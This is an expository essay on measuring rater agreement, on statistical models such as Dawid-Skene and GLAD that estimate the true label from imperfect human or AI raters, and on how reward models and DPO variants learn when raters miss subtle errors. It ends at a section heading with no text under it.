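Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Journals and reviewers have often expected at least 0.6, and some authorities on alpha recommend 0.67 or 0.80. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary.

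Wong and colleagues argue against using the same threshold for every task. Typical agreement values are 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic and 0.3 to 0.5 for user preferences, where people can reasonably differ. Landis and Koch designed their scale for kappa, but researchers also apply it to AC1. On that scale, agreement in Case A is "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

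One alternative is to work out what a given level of agreement implies about error. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues did this in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (2018) for experts who timed events in videos. They created 4,900 simulated raters by adding different amounts of random and systematic error to 300 reference measurements, then related the raters' agreement to their error. The same could be done for error labels, but the answer would depend on how often the simulated raters missed the same errors. Cases A and B, for example, have the same recall, but kappa is 0.18 in A and 1 in B.

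Raters can agree on labels that are wrong, so no agreement score, however high, makes a set of error labels safe to use as an answer key. A low score is still a useful warning that the instructions are unclear, that raters are missing different errors, or that one rater is much more careful than the others.

### What a study should report

The most useful figures are the raw counts of items that both raters flagged, that only one flagged and that neither flagged. Readers can use these to calculate agreement separately for flags and for passes. Agreement on flags, called positive agreement, is twice the number of items both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both. In Case A it is 8 out of 40, or 20%, while agreement on passes is 98%. Cecil and Freedman's counts give 23% and 91%, which explains how their raters could agree often overall but seldom about where the errors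 were.

Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main statistic before they see the results, so that they can't pick the most flattering one, and to report at least one alternative. James recommends confidence intervals, which matter a lot when flags are rare. If the raters in Case A had happened to share 2 flags instead of 4, kappa would have been 0.08, and with 6 shared flags it would have been 0.29.

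A study also needs some evidence that its ratings are valid. Researchers can plant errors and count how many the raters find, or ask experts to check a random sample of items, including ones that every rater passed. In Case B, a random sample of 100 of the 980 sections that both raters passed would contain about eight errors.

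## Can statistics recover the truth from imperfect raters?

Agreement scores can't show whether raters are right, but some statistical models can estimate how many errors raters missed without an expert to check their work. These models can work well when raters miss errors independently, but if all the raters overlook the same errors, the models may estimate that they missed none.

### Estimating the total from two raters

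Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works for errors. If two raters work independently, the share of the first rater's finds that the second rater also catches is a fair estimate of the second rater's recall. Dividing the second rater's finds by that recall gives the total:

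errors in total = (errors the first rater caught × errors the second caught) ÷ errors both caught.

In Case A from the previous section, each rater caught 20 of the 100 errors and both caught 4 of the same errors, so the estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100, which is right. In Case B, both raters caught the same 20 obvious errors, so the estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 20 = 20, which leaves out the 80 subtle errors.

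Real data will usually fall between these extremes. In the earlier example of ChatGPT's code, each rater had an 80% chance of noticing each of 50 easy bugs and a 10% chance of noticing each of 50 hard ones. Two such raters would catch 45 bugs each on average, with 32.5 in common, which gives an estimate of 62 bugs in total when there are actually 100. The estimate will be too low whenever the same errors are hard for both raters.

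The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. If the raters in Case A had shared 2 errors instead of 4, the estimate would have been 200, and with 6 it would have been about 67. False alarms also raise the estimate. If each rater had also flagged 10 error-free sections, with none in common, it would have been 30 × 30 ÷ 4 = 225. Someone therefore has to check the flags before using this method.

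### The Dawid-Skene model

A more general method comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows which is correct. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this with a latent-truth model, which treats the correct answer as unobserved and estimates it together with each rater's error rates.

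For error labels, the model gives each rater a small table of probabilities:

| | Rater flags it | Rater passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Section has an error | *s* | 1 − *s* |
| Section is sound | *f* | 1 − *f* |

Here *s* is the rater's recall and *f* is their false-alarm rate. The model also estimates π, the share of all sections that contain an error. With more than two labels, the table has a row and a column for each label.

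Anyone who knew which sections had errors could work out these tables by counting. Anyone who knew the tables could work out how likely each section was to have an error. The model knows neither, so it alternates between the two:

1. Give each section a provisional probability *q* of containing an error, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Estimate π as the average of *q* over all sections. For each rater, estimate *s* as the sum of *q* over the sections the rater flagged, divided by the sum of *q* over all sections. Estimate *f* in the same way, with 1 − *q* in place of *q*.
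3. Recalculate *q* for each section as π*A* ÷ (π*A* + (1 − π)*B*). To get *A*, multiply together *s* for each rater who flagged the section and 1 − *s* for each rater who passed it. To get *B*, do the same with *f* and 1 − *f*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure, called expectation-maximisation (EM), looks for the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

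The model's estimate can differ from the majority's label. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example, which I restate here in terms of errors.

 Suppose that 20% of sections contain an error and three raters have these error rates:

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Label for this section |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 75% | 40% | Error |
| Second rater | 65% | 30% | Error |
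| Third rater | 90% | 20% | Sound |

If the section has an error, the probability of these labels is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% of sections with errors gives 0.00975. If the section is sound, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The chance of an error is therefore 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three raters flagged the section. The chance is this low because those two raise many false alarms, while the third, who didn't flag it, seldom misses an error.

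The model also gives no weight to raters whose labels don't depend on whether a section is faulty. For example, *s* equals *f* for someone who flags 10% of faulty sections and 10% of sound ones.

With two labels, the model usually needs at least three raters. Two raters can produce four combinations of labels. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: π and two error rates for each rater. Three raters produce eight combinations and so seven independent numbers, which matches the seven unknowns. (Capture-recapture manages with two raters because it assumes that there are no false alarms, which removes two of the five unknowns.)

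The model also has to assume that most raters do better than chance. Otherwise, it could fit the labels equally well by swapping the meanings of "error" and "sound" and treating every good rater as a terrible one.

### Cases A and B with a third rater

Suppose a third rater joins each case. In Case A, this rater also catches 20% of the errors, independently of the others. In Case B, the rater catches the same 20 obvious errors as the others. The counts for Case A are averages.

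| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Sections that all three raters flag | 0.8 | 20 |
| Sections that exactly two flag | 9.6 | 0 |
| Sections that exactly one flags | 38.4 | 0 |
| Sections that nobody flags | 951.2 | 980 |
| Dawid-Skene's estimate of the number of errors | 100 | 20 |
| Dawid-Skene's estimate of each rater's recall | 20% | 100% |
| True number of errors | 100 | 100 |
| True recall of each rater | 20% | 20% |

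In Case A, the model correctly estimates the raters' low recall and produces better labels than a majority vote. A majority vote would mark only about 10 of the errors, because the rest have fewer than two flags. Dawid-Skene estimates that these raters never raise false alarms, so it treats a single flag as enough and marks about 49. The other 51 have no flags. The model gives every unflagged section the same 5.4% chance of containing an error, so it can estimate how many errors remain but not where they are.

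These results assume that each count equals its average. In a real sample of this size, all three raters would agree on about one error, so the estimates would be very uncertain.

In Case B, the model estimates that the raters are perfect and assigns zero probability that any of the 80 subtle errors is an error. Adding raters who miss the same errors would only strengthen this wrong result.

Dawid-Skene assumes that raters' labels are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether a section has an error, one rater's label doesn't help us predict another's. This fails in Case B, where a rater flags a randomly chosen error 20% of the time, but always flags it if another rater did. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that MACE and GLAD, two well-known successors to Dawid-Skene, make the same assumption.

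A partial overlap in blind spots can also mislead the model. If three raters check 1,000 sections that contain the 50 easy and 50 hard errors from the earlier example, Dawid-Skene estimates that there are 52 errors instead of 100 and that each rater's recall is 79% instead of 45%. The model treats most sections with hard errors as error-free, so it counts correct flags on them as false alarms. It gives a section with one flag only a 32% chance of containing an error, although these raters raised no false alarms.

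Human raters do share blind spots of this kind. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a collection of texts in which people marked names and tended to miss the same hard-to-identify ones, which increased their agreement on wrong labels.

### Models in which some items are harder

One response is to let items differ in difficulty. GLAD, published in 2009, gives each rater an ability *a* and each item an ease *b*, and sets the chance of a correct label at

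1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*ab*)).

For an easy item, *b* is large and a capable rater is almost always right. As an item gets harder, *b* approaches zero and the chance of a correct label approaches 50%, so in GLAD even capable raters are guessing on the hardest items.

That describes subtle errors poorly, because raters who overlook a false sentence nearly all pass it, which makes them much worse than a coin flip. GLAD can't represent this for competent raters, and it will treat a subtle error that everybody passes as an easy, sound section. It also assumes that a rater is equally accurate on faulty and sound items, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, whereas Dawid-Skene estimates the two rates separately. The same paper recommends trying these models when AI models agree poorly, with a kappa below 0.4, or when items vary in difficulty. Case B would not show the first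 sign, because agreement there is perfect.

GLAD resembles item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure.) A researcher could use the same formula for recall, the chance that a rater flags a real error. Unlike GLAD, this version allows recall to fall well below 50% on subtle errors.

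But a school examiner knows the correct answers. When the correct answers are unknown, an error that no rater can detect gets the same labels as a correct section. The 980 unflagged sections in Case B could contain no errors, 80 errors or 500. A difficulty model can estimate how many there are only by assuming how difficulty varies, for example that it follows a bell curve, and we can't use the labels to check that assumption for the errors nobody noticed.

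### How often do raters make the same mistakes?

Most recent tests of independence use AI judges, because researchers can easily have ten models label the same items. They often express the result as an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their mistakes. If the mistakes are uncorrelated, ten judges count as ten. If all the judges make exactly the same mistakes, they count as one.

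In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39 on the main data set, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%.

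Raters can have a low effective number even when their mistakes are independent given the truth. In Case A, the correlation between two raters' mistakes is 0.78 because both make mistakes only on faulty sections, yet Dawid-Skene works perfectly. To account for this, Kohli simulated independent judges with the real judges' error rates for each correct label and level of difficulty. A majority vote of the simulated judges was right 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel, so most of the gap must come from mistakes that the judges shared for other reasons.

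Better judges may share more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers for which the better answer was known. Its ten smaller judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same item 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been, even though they came from different companies.

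There is less direct evidence about people. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth about four to six independent ones, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. However, Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority choice of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. This makes human raters look more independent than they are. Kohli also drew labels from each item's overall distribution instead of following individual raters, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether particular people share blind spots.

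### Models of shared mistakes

Instead of assuming that raters are independent, a model can try to estimate which ones err together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges. If *y* is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, the log-odds of an error are

*b*₀ + the sum of *aⱼyⱼ* over all judges + the sum of *bⱼₖyⱼyₖ* over all pairs of judges.

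Without the last sum, this is an ordinary weighted vote. If two judges tend to raise the same false alarms, their pair term is negative, so their two flags together count for less than the two flags added separately. When the judges' dependence is the same for faulty and sound items, the pair terms cancel and a weighted vote with corrected weights is enough.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that ignoring dependence between judges can reduce accuracy, however many judges there are. In one of their examples, each judge flags half of the items in both categories, so no single judge's vote is informative. But the judges tend to vote together on one category and separately on the other. A model that uses their agreement becomes almost perfect as the panel grows, while a model that assumes independence does no better than it would without the votes.

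In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate the quality of an answer from other features that bias many judges at once, such as its length. One version of their method needs three groups of judges that are independent once quality and the shared bias are taken into account. The method normally assumes that the hidden factor with the strongest effect on the judges' scores is quality. This is risky for subtle errors, because judges may respond more strongly to fluency than to one wrong number. The paper suggests using a small set of human ratings when this assumption is doubtful, but those ratings will help only if the human raters notice the errors.

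This table compares the accuracy of a simple majority vote with the two kinds of model:

| Task | Majority vote | Model that assumes independence | Model of shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (Kohli) | 72.0% | 70.7% | – |
| More plausible of two explanations (Kohli) | 88.7% | 89.5% | – |
| Better of two summaries (Zhao, Shin and colleagues) | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |
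| Better of two chatbot answers (Zhao, Shin and colleagues) | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
| Factual errors in summaries (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Dawid-Skene, or a similar model, helped a great deal on one task and did real harm on another. The models that account for shared mistakes did better but were also unreliable. The figures for CARE come from the better of its two versions on these tasks, and the other version did worse than a majority vote on three of six data sets. Without known answers, a user could not tell which version to choose.

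The last row is closest to the problem of subtle errors. About half of the 1,100 summaries contained errors that a model had planted to resemble correct text. The best method was right only 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Models of dependence also need more data. With three raters, the full pairwise model has 13 unknowns but only seven independent numbers to estimate them from. With six raters, it has 43 unknowns and 63 numbers. No number of raters would settle Case B, because the labels fit 20 errors with perfect raters and 100 errors with a shared blind spot equally well. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) is more cautious and works out every set of error rates logically consistent with the votes, including those with shared mistakes. For Case B, the results would include both explanations.

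Another way to find suspicious agreement is to ask judges the same question in different ways. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) presents a risk score that depends partly on whether judges change their verdicts when the two answers swap places or the instructions change. In one case, every judge chose the wrong answer, but the risk score was very high because the verdict was so sensitive to these changes. On a large set of chatbot comparisons, the panel was wrong on 34% of all items and on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. That is a modest improvement on the 22.2% error rate in the half with the lowest uncertainty under Dawid-Skene. An item would still look safe if the judges overlooked a false sentence under every set of instructions.

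### Known answers

The most direct remedy is to include some items whose correct answers the researcher knows. *IFRS Compliance Verification* notes that even a few of these can substantially improve estimates of rater quality.

Suppose the researcher in Case B plants 50 errors that are as hard to catch as the natural ones, and a rater catches 10 of them. The rater's recall is about 20%, so the 20 natural errors the rater caught imply about 100 natural errors in total. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 11% to 33%, which puts the total between about 60 and 180. That range is wide, but it excludes the model's estimate of 20.

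The planted errors have to be representative of the real ones. If all 50 were obvious, the rater would catch every one and the estimate would be 20 again. Having experts check a random sample of the sections that raters passed avoids this problem, if the experts notice what the raters missed.

Known answers can also help researchers decide how to combine votes. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labeled examples per data set to choose between a simple majority and more complicated rules. This procedure led them to the simple majority on each of eight sets of factual checks. So complicated rules are not always worth using, even when judges make the same mistakes.

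### Combining people and AI judges

Raters with different blind spots provide more information than raters who all miss the same things. Suppose one human rater from Case B is paired with an AI judge that catches 70% of both obvious and subtle errors, with no false alarms. The judge finds 14 of the 20 obvious errors and 56 of the 80 subtle ones, so capture-recapture gives 20 × 70 ÷ 14 = 100, the correct total. If the judge were somewhat better at catching obvious errors than subtle ones, finding 18 and 52 respectively, the estimate would be 78, which is too low but much closer than 20.

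However, Dawid-Skene gives wrong estimates when it is run on the same judge together with both human raters. The two people always agree, so the model estimates that they are perfect and that there are only 20 errors. It then treats the 56 subtle errors that the judge correctly found as false alarms and puts the judge's precision at 20%, when it is really 100%. The AI judge in Cecil and Freedman's medical study at first looked useless for a similar reason.

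Combining the votes of a mixed panel is therefore not enough. Its designer also has to know whether some members tend to miss the same errors, and the test items with known answers should include errors that people tend to miss.

Panels that mix people and models have done well in some tests. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) cites a study by He and colleagues in which combining crowdworkers' labels with GPT-4's was more accurate than using either alone. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system that pools labels from large language models, smaller models and people. It estimates how certain each label is and sends the least certain items to human raters. In one run, accuracy rose from 81% to 88% over successive rounds that included human labels. But if the models all miss the same error, the system would treat their label as certain and might never send the item to a person.

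Mixing different kinds of AI judge can help too. Hossain and colleagues found that large and small models shared few mistakes. Adding five smaller judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone still did better on that data set, at 93.3%. The mixed panel was the most accurate on a second data set, where the leading models had less of an advantage, so the benefit of adding judges with independent mistakes depends on how accurate those judges are.

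### Is disagreement noise or information?

All of these models assume each item has one correct label. Some researchers argue that this is often untrue, and that treating disagreement as error discards legitimate answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. One person may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both answers are right, depending on which event is meant. If most raters chose 1957, a majority vote would discard 1963, and Dawid-Skene would rate the people who chose it as less accurate.

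Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge three chatbot answers to each of 107 questions, many about values or local customs. Three of the 20 judged each set of answers and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the questions, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner hides other answers that a majority accepted.

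The 79% figure is weaker evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If each person had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended the discarded answers on coherent local or practical grounds.

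Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also object that some ratings do not express a real preference, because people will answer a question even if they have no opinion. Others make up a preference on the spot, or understand a word such as "helpful" differently. In an analysis of two human feedback data sets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" would pass a consistency check, so these problems need different solutions.

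Both groups accept that combining labels can work. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that disagreement is mostly random error when raters understand the question the same way, have stable views and can express them properly. Chua and colleagues say that treating disagreement as noise is reasonable when it comes from rating errors.

This leaves room for a latent-truth model of factual errors. Whether 95 or 100 passengers fell ill does not depend on a rater's values, and a rater who overlooks the wrong number has not offered another valid interpretation. Preferences need a different model. As Liu and colleagues explain, a common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score and sets the chance that a rater prefers the first answer at

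1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of first answer − score of second answer))).

This model assumes no hidden correct choice and predicts that raters will split over two answers with similar scores. A single score per answer can still hide differences between groups, so Chua and colleagues' objection applies here too. Dawid-Skene also fits badly when quality varies continuously instead of falling into categories, as *AGORA* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges.

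Many rating tasks mix the two kinds of question. Researchers could ask raters separately whether a claim is false, how serious the error is and which answer they prefer, then use a suitable statistical model for each question. Even then, some factual questions will remain unsettled, such as whether spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. For those, a record of the raters' reasons and sources is more useful than a model's estimate of who was right.

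## What does a reward model learn from raters who miss errors?

Developers often collect only one label for each pair of answers, so a latent-truth model has no second label to compare it with. Any averaging then happens only inside the reward model, which gives similar answers similar scores. If raters' mistakes are random, this mostly works, and the reward model learns a weaker version of the right preference. But if raters miss an error and also like how the wrong answer is written, the reward model can learn to score it higher than the correct one.

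### How choices become scores

With *d* for the gap between the two answers' scores, the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section becomes

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*)).

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, write the quantity to minimise as the average of −log(probability that the model gave to the rater's choice). Suppose the data contain many pairs of the same kind and raters pick the first answer in a share *p* of them. The average loss is then

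−*p* log *P* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *P*).

The slope of this loss with respect to *d* is *P* − *p*. Training therefore widens the gap while *P* is below *p*, narrows it while *P* is above *p*, and settles where the two are equal, at

*d* = log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

The gap between the two answers' rewards is the log-odds that raters pick the first answer. If 75% of raters pick it, the gap is 1.10. If half do, the gap is zero, and if 25% do, it is −1.10. The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct.

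A real reward model scores every answer with one network, so it can't fit each kind of pair separately. The gap it learns also depends on which pairs the network treats as similar.

### Random flips

Suppose that careful raters would pick the right answer 90% of the time, and that a share *ε* of the labels are then reversed at random, for instance by wrong clicks. The right answer's new share is *p*′ = (1 − *ε*)*p* + *ε*(1 − *p*), which can be rewritten as

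*p*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*ε*)(*p* − ½).

| Labels reversed at random | Right answer wins | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

With enough comparisons, a reward model scores the correct answer higher as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. A smaller gap between the scores takes more comparisons to detect.

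### When the wrong answer sounds more assured

Now suppose that one answer contains a subtle error and sounds more assured than the correct one. A rater spots the error with probability 0.2, about the recall of individual raters in the medical study, and then always picks the right answer. A rater who misses it goes by the writing and picks the assured answer with probability 0.7. That second figure is an assumption, although people do report fewer errors in confidently worded text. The right answer wins with probability

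0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

The learned gap is log(0.44 ÷ 0.56), or about −0.24, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

The gap changes sign because raters who miss the error choose by tone, and the wrong answer sounds more assured. If they chose at random, the right answer would still win 60% of the time and the gap would be +0.41. If they pick the assured answer with probability *q*, the right answer wins more than half the time only when recall is above 1 − 1/(2*q*).

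| Raters who miss the error pick the assured answer | Right answer wins at 20% recall | Learned gap | Recall needed to favour the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 60% | +0.41 | above 0% |
| 60% | 52% | +0.08 | above 17% |
| 70% | 44% | −0.24 | above 29% |
| 80% | 36% | −0.58 | above 38% |
| 90% | 28% | −0.94 | above 44% |

A modest improvement in recall can therefore matter a lot. In the 70% case, raising it from 20% to 35% would make the gap positive, even though raters would still miss most errors.

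Collecting more data of the same kind only makes the wrong conclusion firmer. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.64 to 0.15, so a developer could not be sure which answer raters favour. The interval narrows to between −0.37 and −0.12 with 1,000 comparisons, and to between −0.28 and −0.20 with 10,000.

Majority voting makes the problem worse. The majority of five independent raters is right about 39% of the time, less often than a single rater, and the majority of 101 is right only about 11% of the time. A reward model trained on the five-rater verdicts would learn a gap of −0.45, nearly twice as large as before. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the general argument that independent errors centred on the true preference average out, but a shift in one direction survives averaging even when raters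 work independently. The paper is about stressful working conditions and reports no experiment, but the same mathematics applies here.

When the right answer is the more assured one, it wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% of the time, for a gap of 1.15. A reward model can fit both gaps exactly by giving separate credit for being right (0.46) and for sounding assured (0.70). If each case made up half the data, the right answer would win 60% of all comparisons. A developer who looked only at that average might think the labels were noisy but usable, and wouldn't see that tone counts for more than accuracy.

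Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer could help. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a method from HelpSteer2 that multiplies each comparison's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the preference's strength. If raters who spot the error call the right answer much better (3) and everyone else reports a slight preference (1), the right answer's weighted share rises from 44% to 60%, and the gap becomes positive. But if the raters who missed the error report a moderate preference (2), the gap is about −0.04, so the benefit depends on those raters being unsure.

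### Random and systematic mistakes in experiments

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested both kinds of mistake by swapping labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy at predicting the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The average gap shrank much faster, halving at about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The calculation for random flips predicts roughly this pattern, in which the gaps shrink but the ranking stays mostly the same.

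Wu then swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps, which left the signal mostly intact. Swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. After that swap, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of pairs, close to the 44% that changed when Wu swapped half of all labels at random.

These swaps were harsher than real rating because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. Raters who miss a subtle error will still pick the right answer some of the time, and a close pair may contain no factual error. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) ran a milder simulation, in which mistakes were more likely on close calls, and found that training still worked well. Its labels recorded which of two preferences was stronger rather than which of two answers was better. It also created mistakes by making the raters' choices more random, which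 raises the error rate on close calls towards 50% but not past it. The two results are compatible if training is harmed mainly when most labels are wrong on a recognisable kind of pair.

Wu also found that scores followed an answer's length more closely as the labels got worse, with the correlation rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. The swaps were random, so bad labels can leave a reward model relying on surface features such as length even when the mistakes don't favour them.

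Training on checkable answers allows a cleaner comparison, because the researcher knows which answers are right. The model writes several answers to a question, a program accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. A wrong answer that the program accepts corresponds to an error that a rater misses. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on decimal sums and simulated different mistakes in the checking program.

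| Mistake by the checking program | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reverses verdicts at random | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

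The two keywords had different effects because the models wrote differently when they used them. Answers with "Certainly" mostly contained sound arithmetic, while answers with "python" tended to contain imitation code followed by an invented result, so rewarding "python" also rewarded bad arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that final accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" mistake and 0.6% with the "python" mistake.

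The near misses are the closest of the conditions to subtle errors. One version of the program accepted near misses on both sides of the right number, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided program accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. The overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm the errors will do.

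Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion across the wider literature. They describe a result in which random mistakes multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the share of wrong answers accepted, minus the share of right answers rejected. When both shares equal *ε*, this factor is 1 − 2*ε*, as before.

Random mistakes can do harm, though. In one study in the survey, the model Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%. The evidence is also narrow, since most of the tasks are mathematical and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

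### Noise-corrected losses

Several training methods are meant to undo the effect of wrong labels. Many of them modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it replaces the score with how much more likely an answer has become since training began.

Robust DPO starts from an assumed flip rate *ε*. As Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, explains, its formula divides by 1 − 2*ε* and so breaks down at a flip rate of one half. For each comparison, the loss is

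((1 − *ε*) × loss for the label as given − *ε* × loss for the label reversed) ÷ (1 − 2*ε*).

If every label has the same chance *ε* of being reversed, the average of this loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. In effect, the method replaces the observed share *p*′ with (*p*′ − *ε*) ÷ (1 − 2*ε*). In the earlier table, where 20% of labels are reversed, this turns 74% back into 90%.

The correction fails for missed errors because how often raters miss an error depends on the content. Suppose 80% of the pairs contain an obvious error that raters spot 95% of the time, and the other 20% contain a subtle error that they spot 20% of the time. As before, raters who miss an error pick the confident wrong answer 70% of the time. The label is then wrong for 3.5% of the first group and 56% of the second, or 14% overall. A developer who knew this overall rate would set *ε* to 0.14.

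For the subtle errors, the method replaces 44% with (0.44 − 0.14) ÷ 0.72, or about 42%, which moves the gap from −0.24 to −0.34 and makes the reward model's mistake worse. For the conspicuous errors, it gives an impossible share of 115%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, without limit.

No assumed rate below one half would correct the sign of the gap, because dividing by 1 − 2*ε* increases the distance from 50% without changing its direction. Conservative DPO, a simpler method that treats each label as only probably right, would shrink the gap instead. With the same 14% rate, the gap would be −0.17, which still favours the wrong answer.

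Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found this pattern in a simulation. They gave each simulated answer several features, assigned each feature a true weight and reversed some of the labels. In one condition, the reversals depended on a feature that had nothing to do with the true preference. Robust DPO reduced the overall error in the learned weights from 0.67 to 0.56 by bringing them closer to the right size. But it didn't improve the angle between the learned and true weights, which shows whether the features' relative importance is right. That angle was 0.59 with or without the correction, compared with 0.15 when the labels were correct.

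The correction worked better when a real language model was trained on labels with random mistakes. Luo and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in a set of about 20,000 comparisons. After ordinary DPO, the model won 34.5% of contests against one trained on the original labels. Robust DPO raised this to 40.0%, and their own new method raised it to 55.1%. They did not test systematic labeling mistakes with the language model.

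The new method weights each comparison separately. It gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the partly trained model, and can even reverse those labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also object to assuming that every item has the same error rate. They prove that ordinary training fits wrong labels in proportion to how likely each item is to have one. Their method leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar items.

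Both methods should help with scattered mistakes, but they need the partly trained model, or the labels of similar items, to be mostly right. In the example of the assured answer, 56% of the labels are wrong, so a method that removes exceptions may remove the correct labels. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes tied to an answer's features can spoil the starting point their method needs, even when those mistakes are a minority.

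They also prove a limit on what any method can learn from a single label. Suppose the true gap is known, and the label is as likely to have been reversed as not. The best possible test for a reversal is then wrong with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^*d*), where *d* is the size of the gap. This is 27% for a gap of 1 and approaches 50% as the gap approaches zero. To do better on close pairs, a developer needs information from outside the label, such as a second opinion or a source.

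### Real human mistakes

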